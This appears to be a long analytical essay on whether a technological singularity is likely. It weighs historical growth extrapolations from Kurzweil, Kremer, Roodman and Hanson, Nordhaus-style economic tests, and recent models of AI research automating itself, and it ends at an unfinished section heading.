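Vinge focuses on the speed of trial and error. Animals can adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each possibility in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argues that machines running such simulations even faster would bring a world as different from the human past as humans are from "the lower animals".

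But some answers depend on observation, as with Harris's fast-thinking team. A hunter can work out how a deer will react because people have watched deer for generations, but the hunter could not have worked out which mould produces penicillin just by imagining.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky develops another version in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which also appears in the book of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wants to know what returns a mind gets when it puts its gains in intelligence back into becoming more intelligent, and treats human evolution as one source of evidence. The reasoning runs as follows:

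1. A larger brain is costly, because it uses a great deal of energy and makes childbirth more dangerous.
2. Brains in the human lineage nevertheless kept growing, so the extra tissue must have been worth the cost in surviving offspring.
3. Extra tissue probably became more valuable over time because the brain's wiring improved and could make better use of it.
4. Natural selection found these improvements without any foresight, and there is no sign that each one took far longer to find than the last.
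5. Designers who understand what they are improving, and who become more capable as they go, should therefore be able to go further and faster.

The evidence concerns the value of additional brain tissue. It does not show how intelligence increases with size, and Yudkowsky does not claim that a brain four times as large produces a mind four times as good.

The fossil record supports this only in part. Püschel and colleagues found that brain size increased faster in later lineages, as we would expect if returns were rising. The two long pauses and the recent shrinkage are harder to explain, as is *Homo floresiensis*, which survived with a smaller brain than many of its predecessors had. Returns evidently depended on circumstances. Selection also favors surviving offspring rather than inventiveness, so a brain's benefits could outweigh its drawbacks if it helped its owner handle rivals and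 find mates. Reich offers some support for the idea that human intelligence is not near a ceiling. He thinks existing genetic variation is enough to push most traits, including intelligence, well beyond their present range, though probably with serious harm to other traits.

It is also unclear how modest the biological change was. The often-quoted 1% difference between human and chimpanzee DNA covers only single-letter differences in the parts that line up neatly. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* reports that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome does not match another's one-to-one. Much of the mismatch lies in repetitive DNA, so neither percentage measures how much the brain changed.

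### The reply from culture and numbers

The main reply is that people owe their power less to individual intelligence than to what they learn from one another. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate, but did not know all the steps that made it safe to eat. Both men died, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were as intelligent as anyone else, but they lacked knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over many generations.

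Population size matters in this account because a larger, better-connected population has more people to make and remember discoveries. The economist Robin Hanson took a similar position in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He saw the ability to share and accumulate culture as the main human advantage, and expected progress in AI to come from many developers building on each other's work, not from a single system advancing rapidly on its own.

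The strongest evidence for this view is the long delay between modern brains and modern societies. Almost everyone alive descends from a population that lived about 70,000 years ago. Its descendants developed farming and states independently in several parts of the world, so that population probably already had the mental abilities required. But farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Reich calls this gap of tens of thousands of years "a very long fuse". The usual explanation is that the climate became exceptionally stable around the time farming began. Reich finds it hard to believe that the present climate is so exceptional, though colleagues tell him it is. Patel finds it surprising that such a change would lead to farming in so many different environments.

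However, only certain brains can acquire human culture. In 1931, the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took a young chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her alongside their infant son for nine months. Gua did better than the boy at some early tasks, but she never learned to speak. Wild chimpanzees live in groups and pass on local ways of using tools, yet they have not built one invention on another as people have. Some biological change had to come first, and its effects were disproportionately large, as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

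Machines might also avoid the delay. They can learn from what people have already written down instead of building up a culture from nothing. Developers can copy what one system learns to thousands of others, whereas every human child has to learn what earlier generations already knew. Machines could therefore gain the advantages of culture and a large population much faster than humans did.

But the cultural explanation also suggests that the human leap may have been a one-off. AI systems that learn from human writing already benefit from accumulated knowledge. If the leap had such a large effect because humans crossed the threshold at which knowledge starts to accumulate, further gains in intelligence might have only ordinary effects. Human evolution cannot settle this, because it provides only one example of a species crossing the threshold and none of a species going a similar distance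 beyond it. The argument makes it plausible that a small improvement could have a large effect, but it is weak evidence about how likely or how fast that effect would be.

### A child from 40,000 years ago

Suppose a modern family adopted a newborn from 40,000 years ago. The child would lack some later genetic changes, so it would probably be unable to digest milk as an adult and might be more vulnerable to diseases that spread after people began living in dense settlements. But could the child learn to read, go to university and become an engineer?

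Living people provide the best evidence that the abilities needed for modern life are more than 40,000 years old. The Khoisan peoples of southern Africa and the hunter-gatherers of the central African rainforest have substantial ancestry from groups that separated from other human lineages perhaps 200,000 years ago or more. As Reich says, people from these populations can go to college and do everything that other people do. If the abilities this requires had appeared only in the last 40,000 years, they would have had to appear separately in every branch of humanity.

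The main evidence that the child might struggle is the average polygenic score of Europe's ancient hunter-gatherers, which Reich puts three standard deviations below the modern mean. However, such scores are least reliable when comparing populations with different ancestries and ways of life, as this figure does. Reich attributes the jump in scores from hunter-gatherers to early farmers to migration, and says the genetic predictor is confusing in many ways. The abilities of living people are better evidence. This evidence does not rule out a small average difference in either direction, but it makes it very unlikely that the difference would keep the child from taking part in modern life.

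The case counts against explaining human success by either individual intelligence or culture alone. The child's people were intelligent enough to farm but took another 28,000 years to start, and Gua never learned to talk despite her exposure to human culture. Human biology made it possible to accumulate knowledge, but accumulating it took most of the time. A small gain in machine intelligence could likewise matter enormously and still take a long time to show its full effect, unless machines also accumulate knowledge much faster than people have.

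The same comparison can test each reading of the singularity claim. If tens of thousands of years of cultural progress arrived in a decade, a baby born beforehand could grow up to take full part in the new world, as the adopted child could in ours. If people themselves had changed on an evolutionary scale, that baby would be in Gua's position, unable to catch up however it was raised.

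## Whether past acceleration points to a far faster future

Kurzweil treats the evolution of life and the growth of technology as stages of a single acceleration that has run for billions of years. If it continues, thousands of years of progress could happen within decades, even if no one can explain how AI would cause it. Progress on broad measures of human life did not speed up on his schedule between 2001 and 2026, but 25 years is a tiny part of the record he relies on.

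### From the first cells to the computer

Kurzweil starts from the claim that the time between major steps has been shrinking. In his account, life's first steps, such as primitive cells, took billions of years, while the major changes of the Cambrian explosion, when most animal groups appeared, took only tens of millions. Humanlike species developed over millions of years and *Homo sapiens* over hundreds of thousands. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By AD 1000 a paradigm shift took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years.

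His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* charts this with a dot for each milestone, from the first life to the personal computer. A dot's horizontal position shows how long ago the milestone happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The dots fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

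Critics replied that Kurzweil had picked milestones to fit the line. He answered by combining 15 lists from different sources, but their compilers could all share the same bias, because people remember recent events better than distant ones. If important events had always happened at a steady rate, but people recorded only one for each tenfold step back in time, a list might have entries from 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap is nine-tenths of the age of the milestone that begins it, so the dots form a straight line even though nothing accelerated. A scholar in 1500 who chose milestones the same way could have drawn the same line, ending with the printing press.

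Such a line is also hard to extend into the future. If each milestone is ten times closer to the present than the last, the one from 10 years ago should be followed by others from one year ago, five weeks ago and three and a half days ago. The gaps shrink to nothing on the day someone draws the chart, not in 2045, when Kurzweil expects the singularity. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, faced the same problem with economic data. He measured time back from 2050, which he calls a somewhat arbitrary date, and added a second graph of growth against the size of the economy, which needs no such date.

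Selective memory does not explain all of the apparent acceleration. For most of the Earth's history the only living things were microbes, and the human population grew far faster in 1900 than in 1000 BC. Researchers can estimate population and output, so these are better evidence of acceleration than a list of milestones.

### When one technology runs out

The physicist Theodore Modis, who had gathered many of the milestones that Kurzweil used, drew a different conclusion from them. Most things that grow exponentially follow an S-curve, speeding up at first and then flattening as they approach a ceiling. The early part of an S-curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. At a tenth of its ceiling, a quantity on the standard S-curve still grows at 90% of its original percentage rate, and noisy data would hide the difference. Modis argues that the rate of innovation had stopped rising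 by the late 2010s and had begun to fall. However, his fit also relies on milestones, so it cannot establish a peak if the list is inadequate evidence of acceleration.

Kurzweil accepts that progress in any one technology eventually slows. He argues that as a technology nears its limits, another takes over and improves faster, so the overall trend stays exponential. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes this as a "cascade of S-curves". His main example is computing, which passed from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and a sixth technology to follow.

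Computing since then only partly supports Kurzweil. A reader commenting on *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), a blog post by the economist John Quiggin, reported that Kurzweil's best candidate for the sixth technology was carbon nanotubes, but the chips that run AI in 2026 are still silicon integrated circuits. Engineers kept computing power growing by redesigning those chips and using more of them in parallel, but computing power per dollar has doubled more slowly than Kurzweil projected.

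A successor technology may also fail to arrive. Airliners are no faster than they were in the 1960s, because nothing that followed the jet engine was both faster and affordable. When progress in one technology flattens, we learn only later whether another will take over. Fisher and Severini give an early example of the risk of extrapolating from past growth. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams worked out a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal extraction, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

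### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer offered a reason for the acceleration in a 1993 paper that covers population from one million BC to 1990. In his model, each person has some chance of coming up with a useful idea that everyone can then use, so technology improves faster when there are more people. Better technology, in turn, made populations larger instead of richer for most of history, because families grew until food ran short again.

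Together these make the growth rate of the population proportional to its size. If *p* is the population and *k* a constant, then

(1 ÷ *p*) × d*p*/d*t* = *k* × *p*, which gives *p* = 1 ÷ (*k* × (*T* − *t*)).

This curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at the date *T*. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, but with people in place of computers.

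Kremer found that population growth rose roughly in line with population for most of the record. He also used a natural experiment that began when melting ice sheets raised sea levels, separating Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. When European ships reconnected them, from about 1500 onward, the regions that had started with more land and people had more advanced technology, in the order the model predicts. Flinders Island's population had died out. The sample is only five regions, which differed in much besides population, but this evidence does not depend on guesses about Stone Age population sizes.

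The hyperbola has a poor record as a forecast. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted one to world population and predicted that the population would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population that day was about 8.3 billion. Population growth had peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, because parents had fewer children as they became richer. Ideas continued to raise incomes, but higher incomes no longer increased population growth.

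David Roodman revived the approach in a 2020 essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He replaced population with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, and added random shocks so that the model gives a range of possible paths. Fitted to the past 12,000 years, the model reaches infinite output in 2047 on its median path. He took this to mean that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, though he did not expect output to become infinite.

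Growth in recent decades has been slower than Roodman's curve implies. He points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, and that nobody can be sure this one is different. But Hanson had earlier fitted a plain hyperbola to a similar series, and it predicted that the series would reach infinity in 2004, which did not happen.

According to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, another report from Roodman's foundation (now called Coefficient Giving), standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers very effectively. The loop might then restart, with more output paying for more machines, which produce more output regardless of the birth rate. That would restore the acceleration, but it requires a particular kind of AI, so the argument no longer rests on history alone.

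### Hanson's growth modes

The same history can also be read as a few long periods of steady growth with sudden jumps between them. *A note on historical economic growth* treats as undisputed that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution, but leaves open whether that came from continuous acceleration or a new "growth mode". Hanson took the second view. He fitted three exponential modes to estimates of world product since two million BC, and added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode.

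| Growth mode | Doubling time | Times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | About 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 |

Hanson's extrapolation assumes the next mode will be faster than industry by a similar factor. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three factors gives doubling times of about 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In his illustration with 2.3 weeks, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

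Hanson also fitted a model in which the modes add together, and it matched the data almost as well. This version needs an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, between farming and modern industry, which has a doubling time of 15 years. The last two jumps are then much smaller, about 15-fold and 4-fold. The next doubling time could be 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which past jump it resembles. The forecast therefore ranges from a doubling every two weeks to one every four years, depending on how one divides up the Industrial Revolution.

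A popular version of the forecast has inconsistent arithmetic. Econlib (2008) quotes Hanson as saying that the economy doubles in about 15 years, that a new mode would be 60 to 250 times faster, and that it would then double in "a week to a month". But 15 years divided by those factors is three weeks to three months. Using the 6.3 years in the table instead gives roughly the quoted range.

The 6.3-year doubling time is doubtful. It implies growth of nearly 12% a year, which the world has never come close to. Hanson explained the gap by saying that the world was still in a slow transition and that industry would overtake the older mode in 2020. In his formula, growth at that point is halfway between the two modes' rates, or between 5% and 6% a year. Actual growth has fallen short of that prediction, averaging between 3% and 4% since 2000. It is now a little above 3%, which doubles the economy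 in about 22 years. From there, a jump as large as the farming or industrial one would still cut the doubling time to between five and eight weeks.

Hanson tested both models by refitting them to data that ended in 1900. World product grew 37-fold in the following century. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, and the version he prefers predicted 22-fold, mainly because it placed the industrial transition about 40 years too late. He concluded that the method is worse at predicting timing than growth rates. Its dates for the next transition support this, since they range from 1963 to 2162 and several have passed.

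If a year of progress means growth at today's percentage rate, an economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would take about 59 years, not a decade, to make 20,000 years of progress. It would be growing about 340 times faster than it does with Hanson's 15-year doubling time. It would also have to double more than 1,300 times, which no physical economy could do. At the pace of the farming era, however, 20,000 years of progress is only 22 doublings, which the new mode would complete within a year. In this sense, Hanson's forecast matches the claim about tens of thousands of years of human history.

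### Weak data, few cases

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020) that the case for continuous, hyperbolic acceleration relies heavily on population figures for the distant past. He considers those figures little better than guesses. Without them, the record is equally consistent with slow, uneven growth followed by one large jump at the Industrial Revolution, and a single jump is little evidence of whether another will follow.

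Hanson's series has 54 points, but only two cover the period before 10,000 BC. Both are population estimates from genetic studies: about ten thousand people two million years ago, and about half a million people 750,000 years ago. Nobody measured output before modern times, so the economic historian Brad De Long inferred it from population, assuming that most people lived near subsistence. The estimated growth of the foraging economy therefore depends on how many ancestors geneticists think we had. Roodman has acknowledged that, with data this poor, elaborate statistics may add little to an ordinary argument.

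There are also very few transitions to learn from. Hanson has two economic ones, plus a third that compares brain size with world product, which are different kinds of quantity. He is suitably cautious in the abstract of a later version of his paper, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century. To the charge that such growth is too fantastic to consider, he replies that a forager told about farming, or a farmer told about industry, would have found the forecast just as absurd.

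### Have the richest economies sped up?

Growth in the richest countries has not accelerated. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, even as electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet arrived. Maintaining that rate has required a steadily growing number of researchers, because ideas have become harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* notes that between 2002 and 2024, US growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, when the housing bubble began, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil discusses the "productivity puzzle" this poses for his thesis.

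The economist William Nordhaus designed tests to detect an acceleration before it became obvious. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015), he defines the economic singularity as the point where growth passes 20% a year. He argues that rapid progress in computing does not guarantee this, because electronic output cannot replace food and most production still needs labour, energy and materials.

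The outcome depends on how readily computing can replace those other things. If its price halves and people buy more than twice as much (an elasticity above one), computing takes up a growing share of the economy and gradually comes to determine how fast the economy grows. With an elasticity below one, people buy less than twice as much, and the slow sectors determine growth instead. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes a typical simulation from the paper, in which technology makes capital 10% more productive every year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

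An economy on this path should show signs of it years in advance, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for the owners of capital. Nordhaus looked for seven such signs in US data, mostly from 1960 to 2012, and found two of them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates his test with 12 indicators, three of them based on his. The table compares his results with the lab's readings of 1 July 2026.

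| Expected sign | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but 100 years or more from the threshold | Rising on its earlier trend |
| Information's share of capital rises | Yes, but over 100 years from the threshold | Rising |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | No | Not included |
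| Capital grows faster than output | No | Left out, as the ratio could fall |
| Wages grow faster | No | Not included |
| Spending shifts to fast-improving industries | No | Not included |

Several results were the opposite of what we would expect if a singularity were approaching. The price of capital goods relative to wages fell by 1.5% a year in the 1990s, but by only 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012. Growth in real wages slowed from 2.0% to 1.1% over roughly the same periods. Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% of the capital stock in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012, but information capital was still far from dominant.

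Like Kurzweil, Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, defended Silicon Valley by blaming the official statistics. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy about three-quarters of information technology, so its benefits should appear in their measured output. He estimated that free consumer services were worth $135 billion in 2015, based on the value of the time people spend online. His stated assumptions multiply to about $400 billion, but even that, spread over 20 years, would add only about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

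The Stanford researchers find "no decisive evidence" of a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They rate six indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence. The neutral indicators include output growth and both measures of productivity. The mild ones include rising electricity generation and high real interest rates. The strong ones are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both have been rising for years, and the method compares today's values with a trend held flat after 2010, so the continuation of an old trend can count as strong evidence.

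In these tests, a century of steady growth is strong evidence against a continuous acceleration, but only weak evidence against a sudden jump. Nordhaus gets his 100 years by extending a trend in a straight line, which will give too late a date if the trend is about to steepen. In the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter argues that fast and slow periods tend to persist, so the recent stagnation should push Roodman's date back by at least 20 to 40 years. Under Hanson's model, by contrast, flat figures are normal until just before the change. In his illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040, and by 6% in 2041.

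### Growth in 2025 and 2026

US productivity has improved since 2023, and economists disagree about why. In February 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the view that AI had entered a "harvest phase" after productivity growth doubled in 2025. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article carried by The Nightly, estimated that year's growth at only about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. Output per hour in the first quarter of 2026 was 2.9% higher than a year earlier, according to GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026).

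Productivity is output divided by hours worked, so it can rise because people work fewer hours. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the recent gains came mainly from falling hours, whereas those of the 1990s came mainly from rising output. Some of the output also comes from building AI rather than using it. The economist Jason Furman estimates that data centres and related spending accounted for about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* reports only modest growth in total factor productivity, which also allows for the equipment and other resources workers use. It adds that economists recognised the 1990s surge only when it was well under way.

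Even if all of the recent gain comes from AI and continues, output per hour will take 24 years to double at 2.9% growth a year. At Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year, output doubles in under four years.

### Quiggin's postponed singularity

On 19 October 2026, Quiggin republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). He had been reading a debate about AI and economic growth, and realised that the review already sketched the relevant analysis. The new subtitle, "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", mocks forecasts that keep moving back, but the economic argument does not depend on it.

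The review starts by contrasting computing with everything else. Quiggin waited six weeks for Kurzweil's book to reach Australia from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a book to arrive by steamship. Americans spent more time driving to do the same errands than they had a generation earlier. He thought nothing from recent biotechnology compared with penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

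Like Nordhaus ten years later, John Q concluded that the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation. He thought the elasticity was "a bit greater than one, but not a lot", since computing's share of investment had risen while the part of the economy it drove remained small. He suggested that it might stay near one if most problems eventually become like weather forecasting, where each equal improvement requires multiplying computing power, so cheaper computing brings only steady gains. He called the singularity science fiction for the time being, but would not rule out unprecedented growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

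Six weeks after the October post, he republished the Crooked Timber review with an introduction about the current boom. AI computation is becoming much cheaper and demand is growing fast, but he asks whether demand will grow fast enough to repay the companies building data centres. If superintelligent agents arrive, he expects AI to take over the economy. If they don't, he expects AI to transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave others largely unaffected, and investors to lose most of their money. He finds the second outcome a little more plausible at present, though he says nobody can be sure.

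## Whether AI research can speed itself up

Unlike the extrapolations from history, Good's intelligence explosion depends on AI being able to do the research that improves AI. AI already does part of this work. It is harder to tell whether each round of improvement would be larger or smaller than the last.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is by a group of mostly academics, along with staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. It focuses on software, such as better training methods, because a developer can use an improved system to work on the next improvement almost at once, whereas a better chip takes years to manufacture and install. In the paper's main scenario, the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

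The workforce would still be enormous. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. If an expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's systems, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, but even 2 million would far exceed the thousands of researchers that leading AI companies employ.

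Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, because they would often duplicate each other's work and the easy discoveries would soon run out. Whether progress accelerates depends on how strong these two effects are.

### The equation for the loop

Economists who study innovation use an equation that includes both. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power yields, and let *E* be the amount of research labour. Then

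d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ.

The exponent λ (lambda) reflects duplication of effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but increases it by only 68% if λ is 0.75. The exponent β (beta) reflects ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth from the same number of researchers falls by 29% each time *A* doubles.

While people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on fixed computing power, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The pace of progress, measured as the percentage growth rate of *A*, is then

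(1 ÷ *A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β),

where *c* is a constant. The pace rises as *A* rises if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, *r* = λ ÷ β, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times research output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of *A* takes less time than the last. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if it is below 1, each takes longer.

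If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, then *r* is 1.5, and each doubling of *A* multiplies the pace by 2^0.25, a rise of 19%. The pace reaches ten times its starting value after about 13 doublings, when the software is 10,000 times as efficient as at the start. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, roughly the current rate, that takes about 25 months. If β is 1 instead, *r* is 0.75 and each doubling slows the pace by 16%.

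Chalmers's speed explosion is the extreme case in which λ is 1 and β is 0, so every doubling of speed also doubles the pace. Any value of *r* above 1 eventually gives a singularity in the mathematical sense, but a smaller gap between λ and β makes the approach to it much slower.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β rather than for the ratio. In the example, the ratio is 1.5, while Ord's *r* would be 1.25. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, but their values are not interchangeable.

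### Estimates of r

In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for three subfields of AI research by comparing improvements in training efficiency with the number of people publishing papers in each subfield. Their central estimates, between 1.2 and 1.9, all imply that progress would accelerate. But the 90% intervals are much wider (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes values below 1, at which the loop would fade.

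Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how fast progress would accelerate. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of *A* raises the pace by about 31%. If *A* starts out doubling every four and a half months, progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation assumes full automation, no other bottlenecks, and a constant *r*.

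A λ of 1.40 is odd, though. It means that twice as many researchers make about 2.6 times as much progress, as if they made each other more productive instead of duplicating work. If we keep the same *r* but cap λ at 1, as most models do, β falls to 0.72 and reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months. The time changes even though *r* doesn't, because *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference between λ and β.

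The estimate of λ is probably this high because computing power grew at the same time as the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones, so its value depended on the growth in computing power. In a loop that ran on a fixed supply of chips, *r* would be lower than the historical figures suggest.

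Other errors could mean the true value is higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out gains made after the main training run, such as better ways of connecting models to tools. Counting systems may also undervalue the more capable ones, since many mediocre researchers may never match one exceptional researcher. Ho and Whitfill measured returns on training efficiency, but nobody has shown that these match returns on the efficiency of running a trained system, which determines how many AI researchers can run on the available chips.

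These equations may also not hold at the much faster rates of improvement the loop would involve, because economists developed them for technologies that improve by a few percent a year. The estimates make acceleration after full automation plausible, perhaps more likely than not if diminishing returns were the only obstacle, but they are too uncertain to support a timetable.

### Experiments need computing power

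AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If the number of researchers multiplies but the number of chips does not, researchers could come up with ideas faster than they can test them.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily thinking can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing their experiments better, and the condition that λ must exceed β still applies. If σ is below 1, computing power caps research no matter how many AI researchers there are. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

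In between, at a σ of 1, labour counts only in proportion to its share of research. If labour and computing contribute equally, λ must be more than twice β, so *r* must exceed 2.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that buys much more computing power per employee when the price falls is treating computing and employees as substitutes. The first of their two models gave an estimate of 2.58, which would let the loop continue.

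Their alternative model counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs, rather than raw computing power. Those runs grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. With this model, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

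The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption also fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, but the second model depends on that number varying. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate "could be badly wrong".

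The practical question underlying both models is whether small experiments show what will work in large ones. Researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might become better at this than people. But small tests can miss the improvements that matter most at large scale, as the transformer's history suggests. Until AI companies publish how much computing power their experiments need, this is probably the most serious unresolved objection to the idea that AI research could speed itself up through software improvements alone.

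### More AI researchers, or better ones?

The simple equation treats a million copies of a weak AI as equal to a smaller number of strong ones. As Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, this has the strange implication that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

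Tadepalli's model separates improvements in capability from improvements in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, more and more AI researchers work on the same tasks, while the remaining tasks are limited by the speed of human researchers. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of chips is spread over more tasks, so each gets less computing power. The slower kind of improvement therefore limits the pace of the feedback loop, and the returns on both must exceed 1 for AI research to keep speeding itself up.

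This version of the loop does not require full automation. If AI could do unlimited work on every task open to it, human researchers would be the only limit, and they could concentrate on the remaining tasks. With the σ of 0.61 between tasks that Tadepalli uses, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises the ceiling on research almost sixfold. Research can therefore accelerate indefinitely even if some tasks always need a person, as long as the share of those tasks keeps shrinking fast enough.

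Tadepalli used published estimates of progress in efficiency. He measured capability with the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have doubled every four to seven months.

| | Estimated return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
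| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Capability seems to be improving fast enough for an explosion, while efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. The share was zero among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The 49% also does not account for any shortage of computing power for experiments, so it is closer to a conditional probability than an overall forecast.

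Time horizons may also overstate capability. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, whereas research includes deciding which problems are worth working on. In November 2026, METR added more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI ability in one task, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If this kind of judgement improves slowly, the share of research that only people can do will stop shrinking, and the loop will stop accelerating.

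Chan and colleagues add that AI may run short of training data, because they expect the amount of text on the internet to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models have partly avoided this limit in mathematics and coding, where they can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. AI research offers similar feedback, since an agent can change a training method and see whether the result improves. This gives AI research an advantage over fields such as biology, where feedback from the physical world is slow.

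They conclude that there is a coherent path to an intelligence explosion and that it fits the existing evidence, but that AI has not yet made research productive enough to start one. They think AI is getting closer to that point.

### Are ideas getting too hard to find?

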